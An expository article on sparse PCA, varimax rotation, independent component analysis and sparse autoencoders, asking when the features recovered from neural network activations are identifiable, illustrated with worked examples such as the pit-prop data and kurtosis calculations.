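# Sparse PCA, dictionary learning and the identifiability of features in neural network activations

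## What is being decomposed, and what would make the answer unique?

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) and dictionary learning describe a large table of numbers using a limited number of parts. Both force many entries of the description to zero, because a part with few non-zero entries is easier to read. Statisticians have used sparse PCA on questionnaires and gene-expression data for about two decades. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have used dictionary learning, mostly in the form of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the hope that the parts will match whatever the network represents. Statisticians asked whether the data determine the parts that PCA finds, or whether a quite different set would work as well, long before anyone asked the same about neural networks.

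### The matrix and its factors

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, such as one token of text (a word or a piece of one) or one patch of an image. Stacking the activations of the same layer for n inputs gives a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector. The researcher chooses n, while the network's architecture fixes d. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, so its X has 8 billion rows and 512 columns.

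All the methods share the form X ≈ ZWᵀ. The matrix W has d rows and k columns, and each column is a direction in the space of activations. The matrix Z has n rows and k columns, and records how much of each direction each input contains. For a single input i this reads

xᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁w₁ + zᵢ₂w₂ + … + zᵢₖwₖ,

a weighted sum of directions. In PCA and its variants the columns of W are components, their entries are loadings, and the entries of Z are scores. In dictionary learning the columns are atoms and the rows of Z are codes. The methods differ in how large they let k be and in what they demand of Z and W.

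PCA is the oldest of them. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. Its use on neural networks is not new either: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. After subtracting the mean of each column of X, PCA solves

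minimise ‖X − ZWᵀ‖² subject to WᵀW = I,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries and the constraint makes the components perpendicular and of length one. The solution, as Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, set out, comes from the singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ. Keep the k largest singular values on the diagonal of D and the matching columns of U and V, and take Z = UD and W = V. No other matrix of rank k lies closer to X in squared error.

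Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, give a table of five observations of three variables that two components reproduce exactly, apart from rounding. The loadings are 2, 1.41 and 0 for the first component and 0, 1.41 and 2 for the second. The first observation has scores of 0.31 and 0.05, so its first variable should be 0.31 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.62, and the table has 0.63. These components are easy to interpret because the first involves only variables one and two, and the second only variables two and three. Ordinary PCA with two components also reproduces the table exactly, but its loadings work out at 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50 for the first component and 0.71, 0 and −0.71 for the second. A reader would interpret these as all three variables together and the first variable against the third. Park and colleagues built the table from the sparse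 components, but PCA does not recover them.

PCA gives a definite answer all the same, because it adds a convention to the fit. The first component must capture as much variance as any single direction can, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Without that ordering rule, Park and colleagues point out, the least-squares problem has many solutions. (Some papers also speak of weights, the coefficients that produce the scores from the original variables. Weights and loadings coincide in ordinary PCA and come apart in sparse PCA.)

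### Why researchers look for other axes

A layer already has a set of axes, its neurons, but many neurons stand for more than one thing. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in their own language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

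The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it kept more than two and let their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can filter out much of it.

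*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the activation's inner products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the two negative values, and recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an input that contains none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. How well superposition works depends on which features occur together in the data, as well as on their directions.

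Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two orthogonal features lie at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, but rotating the axes separates them. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron in a model that must predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. A polysemantic neuron is thus rather weak evidence for superposition, though it is good evidence that examining neurons one at a time will not be enough to understand a network.

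### Sparsity, and more atoms than dimensions

If superposition is real, W must have more columns than X (k > d), which makes the dictionary overcomplete. The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained ranged from 512 atoms (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). PCA cannot produce more than d components, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

When a dictionary is overcomplete, infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation, even if the dictionary is correct, and only requiring sparsity narrows the choice. Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero entries in a vector, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. For example, the code (3, 0, −1, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4. L0 is what people ordinarily mean by sparsity, but finding the code with the smallest L0 is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently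 in general. L1 is much easier to minimise, but it also penalises size, so doubling every entry doubles L1 while leaving L0 unchanged.

Sparse PCA usually makes the components sparse, so that each component involves few of the original coordinates, whereas dictionary learning makes the codes sparse, so that each input is represented by few atoms.

### Interpretable, identifiable, true

People use the word "feature" for several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it. If we define a feature more neutrally, as a component or atom together with the pattern of inputs on which it is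 active, we can ask three questions separately.

A feature is interpretable if a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe when it is active. It is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions determine it, up to the order and sign of the features. It is true if later layers of the network compute with it.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) turn the second of these into a formal condition. Suppose two SAEs are trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The model is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the atoms, with sign changes where necessary, brings the second dictionary within a small distance of the first and, for almost every input, the second code within a small distance of the first. This condition does not refer to human concepts. Nelson and colleagues observe that most interpretability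 research has judged identifiability by checking features against concepts that people recognise, which confuses it with interpretability.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English, and the second is 1 for a question and 0 for a statement. The four kinds of text are equally common. The same activations can also be described along the two diagonals, which are the sum and difference of the coordinates, each divided by √2 to give a direction of length one.

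| Text | French | Question | Sum direction | Difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English question | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| French question | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Anyone could put the diagonals into words. The sum direction is "French or a question, and most of all both", and the difference direction sets French statements against English questions. But PCA ranks directions by variance, and in this layer every direction has a variance of exactly 0.25. The diagonals have no better claim than the original axes, or than any other perpendicular pair. Suppose further that later layers ignore both coordinates. The difference direction is then interpretable, but PCA cannot identify it and the network does not use it. (A method that took account of more than variances could tell the axes apart here, so identifiability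 is always relative to a set of assumptions.)

If a later layer did read the French coordinate, pushing activations along the difference direction would change the output, because the two directions overlap. A successful intervention therefore does not identify which direction the layer reads. Barez and colleagues similarly say that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

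The same difficulty arises in trained networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no distinction between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them under several methods of analysis. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by rotating the axes of a layer in AlexNet, an image classifier, and scoring how well each direction detected known visual concepts. Rotation lowered interpretability significantly, and for most concepts a single unit was a better detector than the best rotated direction. The second result looks more reliable because it rests on a score for each concept. It suggests that the neurons of such a layer form a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture or training makes special. Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect one because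 an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry between directions.

A readable feature does not have to reflect anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to language models with random parameters. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A high average score is therefore not enough evidence that an SAE has recovered what the network learned in training.

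Activations can also contain information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, the count was easy to decode from certain final-layer activations, but swapping those activations for others did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, swaps did flip predictions, although probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split among SAE features. Perturbing features used only by a probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while perturbing a smaller shared set affected both.

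A description of a feature based on one dataset may not hold on others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons, and linear combinations of them, in the language model BERT that appear to encode one simple concept but actually encode something far more complex. The paper recommends distinguishing directions that encode a concept within one dataset from those that encode it in general.

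*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of networks trained on Boolean functions, which was feasible because the networks were small. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. It raises the possibility of a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation need not be unique and only has to predict behaviour or help someone change it. That standard seems reasonable for steering a model, but it is harder to accept for the claim that a network contains a particular feature. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs of a method disagree about the features, they cannot both have recovered the ground truth. Agreement proves less, since two runs can share an error, but researchers can check it on real activations, where the true features are unknown.

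### Three old problems

Decompositions from PCA and its sparse variants can fail to be unique in three known ways, all of which could also occur with activations. First, components and scores can rotate together without loss of fit, as the diagonals did in the invented layer. Second, the analyst must choose how heavily to penalise non-zero entries and how many parts to allow, and different choices may produce different parts. Third, sparse methods improve a starting guess step by step, and Park and colleagues warn that they can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A second run from a different random seed may then return different features. Run-to-run stability is the degree to which different runs return the same features.

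## When can the axes of a low-rank decomposition be recovered?

The rotation ambiguity takes one line of algebra. Let R be an orthogonal k × k matrix, so that RRᵀ = I. Such a matrix turns or reflects the axes and leaves lengths and angles alone. If we replace the scores Z by ZR and the components W by WR, then

(ZR)(WR)ᵀ = ZRRᵀWᵀ = ZWᵀ.

Applying R changes no entry of the reconstructed table, so the squared error stays the same. With two components, R amounts to a single angle (apart from reflections), and every angle gives another solution. With k components there are k(k − 1)/2 angles, or 45 for ten components. If the new axes need not be perpendicular, any invertible matrix M can replace R, as long as we multiply W by the transposed inverse of M. The sparse components and the PCA components of the small table that Park and colleagues built differ in this way. If the kth singular value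 is larger than the next one, the fit determines the k-dimensional space that the components span, but not the axes within it.

### How PCA fixes its axes

PCA removes the freedom to rotate by requiring perpendicular components in order of variance, which also makes the scores uncorrelated. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of score variances, which are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. After a rotation R, the scores have covariance RᵀΛR. If all the eigenvalues differ, this matrix is diagonal only when R just reorders the components or flips their signs, so the convention leaves one set of axes. If two eigenvalues are equal, their block of Λ is λI, and RᵀλIR = λI for every rotation of those two components, so any perpendicular pair in their plane meets the conditions. The invented layer with French and question coordinates was an example.

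Eigenvalues that are merely close cause nearly as much trouble, because real covariances come from finite samples. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1.01 and 1.00. In a sample of 10,000 points their measured covariance will typically miss zero by about 0.01. A covariance of c tilts the first component by an angle φ with

tan 2φ = 2c / (λ₁ − λ₂),

which here equals 2, so the tilt is about 32°. Had the variances been 2 and 1, the same error would have tilted the component by about half a degree. Two samples from one source can therefore give very different components that explain almost the same variance.

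Even well-separated eigenvalues do not guarantee that the axes are meaningful. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, analysed citations among 22,688 academic journals. When they plotted one principal component against another, the journals lay along streaks that radiated from the origin but did not line up with the principal component axes. Peter Hoff, who opened the discussion printed with the paper, complained more generally that standard matrix factorisations rely on arbitrary constraints, rather than the data, to single out one of many equally good solutions.

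### Simple structure and varimax

Psychologists had wanted interpretable axes since the 1930s. Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed multiple-factor analysis, wanted each factor to correspond to a scientifically meaningful category. (A factor has loadings and scores, as a component does.) For example, two factors may summarise students' exam answers well, but the analyst would like the linguistic questions to fall on one axis and the mathematical questions on the other.

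Thurstone's remedy, which he called simple structure, was to choose the rotation that leaves as few non-zero loadings as possible in each row, so that each test involves few factors. Rohe and Zeng (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, reprint the five criteria he gave in 1947. For example, each test should have at least one zero loading, and for any pair of factors only a few tests should load on both. Thurstone plotted every pair of factors by hand and looked for a cluster of points at the origin with two streaks running out of it. If the points filled a circle evenly instead, he thought no placement of the axes would be convincing. He believed his criteria were probably enough to make the solution unique, but he had no proof.

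He complained that the idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Charles Spearman and many others objected that all the rotated solutions fit equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved this for Gaussian factors. In the first version of their paper, Rohe and Zeng (2020) cite Cosma Shalizi, who later raised the same objection by asking, if we may rotate the factors as we like, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Textbooks still report Anderson and Rubin's result, and then recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret.

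By then analysts had computers to do the rotating. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published the criterion that remains the most popular, varimax. For a matrix U with n rows and k orthonormal columns, it picks the rotation R that maximises

v(R, U) = Σⱼ { (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢⱼ⁴ − [ (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢⱼ² ]² },

where i runs over the rows and j over the columns. The expression in braces is the variance of the squared entries in column j. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many that are close to zero. Because the columns are orthonormal, the second term is the same for every rotation, and varimax simply maximises the sum of the fourth powers.

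A single point shows why fourth powers lead to sparsity. If the point lies at distance one from the origin, then x₁² + x₂² = 1 and

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²,

which is largest when one of the coordinates is zero. The point (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.54, and the same point gives 1 once an axis passes through it. For a cloud of points the contributions add up, so the best axes run along the streaks, if there are any. Each solution comes in k! × 2ᵏ versions that differ only in the order and signs of the columns. Kaiser's concern was with loadings, but U can equally well hold scores, and Rohe and Zeng rotate both. Varimax changes nothing in the fit, whereas sparse PCA obtains its zeros from a penalty and usually gives up some fit for them.

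### What the distribution of the scores adds

Spearman's objection is correct about fit. But the scores also have a distribution, and a rotation may change that. For independent Gaussian scores of variance one it does not, since their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + … + zₖ²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotated scores have exactly the same density, so no statistic of any kind could reveal the original axes. As Rohe and Zeng point out, a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860 supplies the converse: among independent variables, only Gaussian ones have this property. Independent factors with any other distribution leave some trace of their axes in the data.

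Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, can pick up the trace. Take two independent sources s₁ and s₂, each of which is 0 with probability 0.9 and +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each. The variance of a source is 0.1 and its fourth moment is also 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. In a plot of the two sources, 81% of the points sit at the origin, 18% on one of the axes and 1% off both. Now measure the data along a direction at angle θ to the first axis:

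y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ.

The variance of y is 0.1 whatever the angle, which leaves PCA nothing to choose by. The fourth moment is

0.1(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 × 0.1² cos²θ sin²θ.

Dividing by 0.1², and replacing 2cos²θ sin²θ by 1 − cos⁴θ − sin⁴θ, gives

kurtosis(θ) = 3 + 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from the first axis | Kurtosis, sparse sources | Kurtosis, Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 3 |
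| 15° | 9.1 | 3 |
| 30° | 7.4 | 3 |
| 45° | 6.5 | 3 |

Beyond 45° the kurtosis of the sparse data rises back to 10 at 90°, where the second source lies. Someone who knew nothing about the sources could find both by rotating the axes until the kurtosis peaked, but this would not work with Gaussian sources because there is no peak.

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derive the same formula for any number of independent sources with mean zero, equal variance and a common kurtosis κ. Along a direction of length one with coordinates a₁, …, aₖ, the kurtosis is

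3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + … + aₖ⁴).

The sum of fourth powers reaches its maximum of 1 only when the direction coincides with a single source, so maximising fourth powers finds the sources if κ is above 3.

### Rohe and Zeng's theorem

Rohe and Zeng turned this reasoning into a theorem about PCA followed by varimax. They assume that the expected data table is ZBYᵀ, where Z contains the unknown scores, Y contains the loadings, and B is a k × k matrix that links the two. The observed entries vary independently around their expected values. The rows of Z are independent draws from one distribution, the k scores within a row are independent of each other, and each score has variance 1 and kurtosis above 3.

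The procedure centres the table, computes its k leading singular vectors and applies varimax to them. Without noise, the left singular vectors would be the true scores after centring, standardising and an unknown rotation. PCA uses only variances and covariances, but the vectors it returns still preserve the rest of the scores' distribution, including kurtosis. With unlimited data, the rotation that maximises the varimax criterion exactly undoes the unknown rotation, up to order and sign. For finite, noisy tables, Rohe and Zeng prove that every row of estimated scores converges to the true row as the numbers of rows and columns grow in proportion, even if most entries of the table are zero. Cape (2024), in *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction*, also shows that for certain random networks the errors are approximately Gaussian in large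 samples, with an explicit formula for their covariance.

The singular vectors must have unit length when varimax starts. In the simplest case they are ZRᵀ, and rotating by R recovers the factors, since ZRᵀR = Z. Common software first multiplies the singular vectors by the square roots of the eigenvalues. If D is the diagonal matrix of these scale factors and they are unequal, the same rotation gives ZRᵀDR, which generally still mixes the factors.

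Sparsity helps because it guarantees high kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with four finite moments has a kurtosis above 3 if it is zero with probability above 5/6 (but not always zero). If a variable s has mean zero and is non-zero with probability p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E s²)² ≤ p E s⁴, so its kurtosis is at least 1/p. For such a variable, being zero more than two-thirds of the time is enough to bring the kurtosis above 3. The sources in the example have p = 0.1 and a kurtosis of exactly 10, the minimum this bound allows. Thurstone asked for zeros to make his solution unique, and under these assumptions they do.

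Varimax can fail when features are not rare. In the invented layer from before, the French and question coordinates are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their kurtosis is 1. Because κ − 3 is now negative, kurtosis is lowest along the true axes. At 45° it is 2, so varimax would rotate the axes to the diagonals and return "French or a question" as a factor. If only a tenth of the texts were French and, independently, a tenth were questions, the kurtosis would be 8.1 and varimax would recover the original coordinates. In the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, Kaizheng Wang gives a similar example in which one factor has two equally likely values, the other is Gaussian, and varimax turns the axes by 45° however much data there is.

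Varimax is not always the best choice, even when its conditions hold. Chen and Xu (2023), in *Discussion*, compared it with a rotation that minimises the sum of absolute values (L1). When they simulated five factors whose scores were zero half the time and Gaussian otherwise, the L1 rotation recovered the scores more accurately. Varimax did better when the scores had heavy tails but no exact zeros. Kurtosis responds to rare large values as well as to zeros, so an analyst who expects exact zeros has reason to use a criterion that targets them.

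### How much data the rotation needs

A kurtosis just above 3 identifies the axes in principle, but the peak is then so shallow that sampling error can easily hide it. Han and Zhang worked out how many observations varimax needs when the only unknown is a rotation and there is no noise. Up to a constant factor, it is enough that n exceeds both

k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² log² n / (κ − 3).

Halving the distance between κ and 3 quadruples the first quantity and doubles the second. They do not know whether this much data is necessary when κ is close to 3.

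They also proved that varimax fails if n is below the order of k², even when the kurtosis is high. With so few points, the axes can run through about k/2 individual observations. A typical observation has a squared length of about k, so an axis through it adds about k² to the sum of fourth powers, and together these axes add about k³. The true axes add only (κ − 3)nk more than arbitrary ones, so when n is small compared with k², the axes through individual observations give the larger sum. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons. With that many factors, k² is about 262,000, far below their 8 billion activations. Factors whose kurtosis is barely above 3 would be a more likely obstacle there than the number of factors.

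Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, saw the effect of low kurtosis in simulations with just two factors and no noise. The average error in the scores is given below as the number of rows increases from 100 to 500 and the number of columns from 200 to 1,000.

| Kurtosis | Error with 100 rows | Error with 500 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.134 |
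| 3.25 | 0.338 | 0.297 |

At a kurtosis of 3.25, the error in the loadings even rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Pensky concluded that low kurtosis can do as much harm as noise.

### Independent component analysis

Researchers in signal processing arrived at the same principle while trying to separate sources, such as several voices, from recordings that each contain a mixture of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that an observation is x = Ms, where the sources s are independent and M is an unknown mixing matrix.

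ICA first whitens the data, transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. If the sources have variance one, the covariance of x = Ms is MMᵀ. Any square matrix H with HHᵀ = MMᵀ can be used to whiten the data (PCA supplies one), giving H⁻¹x = H⁻¹Ms. The matrix Q = H⁻¹M satisfies QQᵀ = I, so when there are as many sources as dimensions, whitening reduces the unknown mixing to an unknown rotation, even if the columns of M are not perpendicular. Whitening cannot determine this rotation, because every rotation of whitened data is also white. ICA therefore looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible by some measure. At most one source may be Gaussian, because rotating two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

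Peter Bickel and co-authors, also in the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper, explain how close ICA is to varimax. FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, can work by maximising the sum of (κ − 3)² over the coordinates. Squaring the difference lets it use sources with a kurtosis below 3 as well as above, so it would recover the French and question coordinates whether French was common or rare. Varimax works only for kurtosis above 3, which is the case for sparse features. Results on ICA usually assume little or no noise and as many observed signals as sources, while Rohe and Zeng allow a large, noisy table with few factors. Both arguments require at least as many dimensions as sources. With more sources than dimensions, M has more columns than rows, and no rotation of the whitened data can separate all the sources.

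### Independence and meaning

Real factors are seldom independent. Rohe and Zeng stress that independence is sufficient for their theorem but not necessary, and report that varimax works well in practice with correlated factors. They cite Kaiser, who compared varimax factors with those from a more elaborate correction for correlation and found an average correlation of 0.99 between the two versions over 40 or 50 studies. The correction therefore made little difference in those studies, but this agreement doesn't show that either version was right.

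The axes also depend on the number of factors, k, which a theorem that identifies the axes for a given k does not determine. When Rohe and Zeng extracted ten factors from the journal citations, the *Annals of Probability* loaded most heavily on mathematics. With fifty, it joined the statistics journals in a factor for probability and statistics, and with a hundred, that factor split in two. All three groupings are sensible, and Rohe and Zeng see no single correct number of factors.

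Several discussants of Rohe and Zeng's paper doubted that identified factors and meaningful factors are the same. Yang Liu described six tests with Gaussian scores that can be explained either by two abilities with a correlation of ¼, each affecting three tests, or by one general ability affecting all six and two independent special abilities. Both explanations imply exactly the same distribution of scores, and psychologists find both useful. Florian Pargent, David Goretzko and Timo von Oertzen looked for Thurstone's streaks in a set of personality questionnaires and smartphone records. They found streaks in the loadings but not in people's scores, so they lacked the evidence that would identify the scores. They could also produce streaks in the scores by filling in missing values and processing the data badly, but the components behind those streaks had no sensible interpretation.

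## How does sparse PCA work, and what does its penalty fix?

Rotation can push many loadings towards zero, but it rarely makes any of them exactly zero. Analysts have often simply ignored loadings below some threshold, which Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin (2003) warn can mislead in *A Modified Principal Component Technique Based on the LASSO*. Sparse PCA instead searches for high-variance components with some loadings exactly zero. As with sparse codes, finding the best component with at most s non-zero loadings is NP-hard, so most methods limit or penalise the L1 norm of the loadings. That penalty also affects the rotation ambiguity, because rotating the loadings generally changes their L1 norm.

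### A limit on the loadings

Jolliffe and colleagues borrowed their limit from the lasso, a form of regression that restricts the sum of the absolute coefficients and thereby sets some of them to zero. Their method, SCoTLASS, finds one component after another. If C is the correlation matrix of the d variables, each component w maximises

wᵀCw subject to wᵀw = 1 and |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ t,

and must be perpendicular to the components before it. Without the limit t this is ordinary PCA. A vector of length one has an L1 norm of at least 1, when it lies on a single variable, and at most √d, when it weights all variables equally. Setting t to √d or more therefore gives PCA, setting it to 1 leaves one variable per component, and a t below 1 has no solution.

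The limit can create an ambiguity that PCA does not have. Suppose two standardised variables have a positive correlation r. A component (w₁, w₂) then has variance 1 + 2r w₁w₂, and PCA weights both variables equally. With t = 1.2, equal weights exceed the limit, and the solutions (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.97) tie for the highest variance. Jolliffe and colleagues note that this tie arises whenever the two variables have equal variances. They also report that SCoTLASS has many local optima, so its answer may depend on the starting point.

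### PCA as a regression

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, found a form that is easier to compute. They noticed that regressing the scores of a principal component on the original variables gives back its loadings, up to scale. A lasso penalty on that regression will then set some loadings to zero. To find all k components together, they put the idea into one objective:

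minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − ABᵀxᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖bⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λ₁ⱼ ‖bⱼ‖₁ subject to AᵀA = I.

Here xᵢ is one observation, and A and B are matrices with d rows and k columns. Multiplying by Bᵀ turns the observation into k scores, and multiplying by A turns the scores back into d variables. The columns bⱼ of B, scaled to length one, are the sparse components. The entries of B are weights, though most of this literature calls them loadings. The middle term, a ridge penalty, matters mainly when there are more variables than observations, because the regression then has no unique solution without it. With plenty of observations, λ can be zero. Each λ₁ⱼ controls the sparsity of component j.

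The algorithm alternates between the two matrices:

1. Set A to the first k components of ordinary PCA.
2. Keep A fixed and regress each Xaⱼ on X with both penalties. The coefficients are bⱼ.
3. Keep B fixed, compute the singular value decomposition XᵀXB = UDVᵀ, and set A = UVᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then scale the columns of B to length one.

Neither step can increase the objective, but the algorithm may still end at a local optimum. Sixteen years later, Zhang, Yang and Xue (2022) wrote in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* that the theoretical guarantees of this popular algorithm were still unknown, and set out to provide them.

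For gene-expression data, Zou and colleagues let λ go to infinity. Step 2 then reduces to soft-thresholding, which moves every entry of XᵀXaⱼ towards zero by λ₁ⱼ/2 and sets it to zero if it would cross. On 144 tissue samples with 16,063 genes, a component with 2.5% of the genes, about 400, explained 40% of the variance, compared with 46% for the first ordinary component. Dropping the small loadings from ordinary PCA explained slightly more variance with the same number of genes.

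### The pit props

The standard test case for sparse PCA is a set of 180 pit props (timbers that support the roof of a mine), which J. N. R. Jeffers analysed in 1967. Each prop has 13 measurements, such as length, moisture content and number of knots. Six ordinary principal components explain 87% of the variance, but each involves all 13 measurements.

Zou and colleagues note that only ordinary principal components are both perpendicular and uncorrelated in their scores. SCoTLASS keeps its components perpendicular, but their scores can be correlated, and the 2006 method guarantees neither property. Adding up the variances of correlated scores counts the shared part twice. To compare the methods on these data, Zou and colleagues therefore regress each component's scores on those of the earlier components and count only the variance that remains.

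| Method, six components | Non-zero loadings (of 78) | Variance, simple sum | Variance, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 78 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| SCoTLASS, t = 1.75 | 47 | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| PCA with small loadings dropped | 47 | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Zou and colleagues | 18 | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| PCA with small loadings dropped | 18 | 82.2% | 71.9% |

Correcting for double counting changes the ranking of the methods. With 18 loadings, thresholding, which drops the small loadings, scores higher than the 2006 method on the simple sum but lower after the correction. The correction lowers SCoTLASS's score by almost 11 percentage points, leaving it well below thresholding with the same number of loadings.

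The sparse components from the 2006 method are easy to interpret. The first has seven non-zero loadings and mostly reflects the size of the prop, its bow and its rings of knots. The second is almost entirely moisture content and density at the time of the test, and the third combines oven-dry density with the number of annual rings. The last three of the six components are single measurements that the method has selected, so each explains 1/13 of the total variance, or 7.7%, as any standardised variable would.

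Thresholding can also select the wrong variables. Zou and colleagues constructed ten variables from two independent factors and a third that is largely a copy of the second. Four variables measure the first factor, four the second and two the third. In the first component of ordinary PCA, the two variables for the third factor have loadings of 0.401 in absolute value, while the four for the second factor have 0.395. Keeping the four largest loadings therefore keeps both variables for the third factor and drops two of the four for the second. Sparse PCA, also limited to four variables per component, selected all four variables for the second factor in one component and all four for the first factor in another.

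### What the L1 term selects

Without its L1 term, the 2006 objective has the full rotation ambiguity. Replacing A by AR and B by BR, where R is any k × k rotation, leaves ABᵀ unchanged, just as rotating Z and W together leaves ZWᵀ unchanged. The squared error therefore stays the same. The ridge penalty also stays the same, because rotation preserves the sum of squares in B, and AR still satisfies the constraint. Chen and Rohe (2021), in the preprint of *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, make the same observation about the squared error. Zou and colleagues prove that the PCA components minimise this objective, but every rotation of them also minimises it, and the algorithm returns the PCA axes only because it starts there.

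The L1 term changes under rotation, so only this term can determine the axes. Suppose λ is zero, the λ₁ⱼ are all equal and very small, and X has more observations than variables. The fit then restricts B almost exactly to rotations of the PCA components, and the L1 penalty selects the rotation with the smallest sum of absolute loadings.

An example with four variables shows the choice. Each variable has variance 1. Variables one and two have a correlation of 0.8, as do variables three and four, and the two pairs are independent. The covariance matrix has the eigenvalues 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Because the largest occurs twice, PCA can determine the plane of the first two components but not the axes within it. One choice is the paired axes,

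(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71).

Rotating them by 45° gives the mixtures

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

At an angle θ between 0° and 90° from the pairs, the total L1 norm is 2√2 (cos θ + sin θ).

| Angle from the paired axes | Variance explained (of 4) | Total L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.6 | 2.83 |
| 15° | 3.6 | 3.46 |
| 30° | 3.6 | 3.86 |
| 45° | 3.6 | 4.00 |

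Even a tiny L1 penalty favours the pairs, but the algorithm may not find them. If it starts exactly at 45°, every loading in a component has the same size, so steps 2 and 3 shrink them all equally and the algorithm stays there. From any other angle it moves towards the pairs, though a smaller penalty makes its steps smaller. Chen and Rohe point out that the algorithm does not search over rotations, and suggest that doing so could reach a lower value of the objective.

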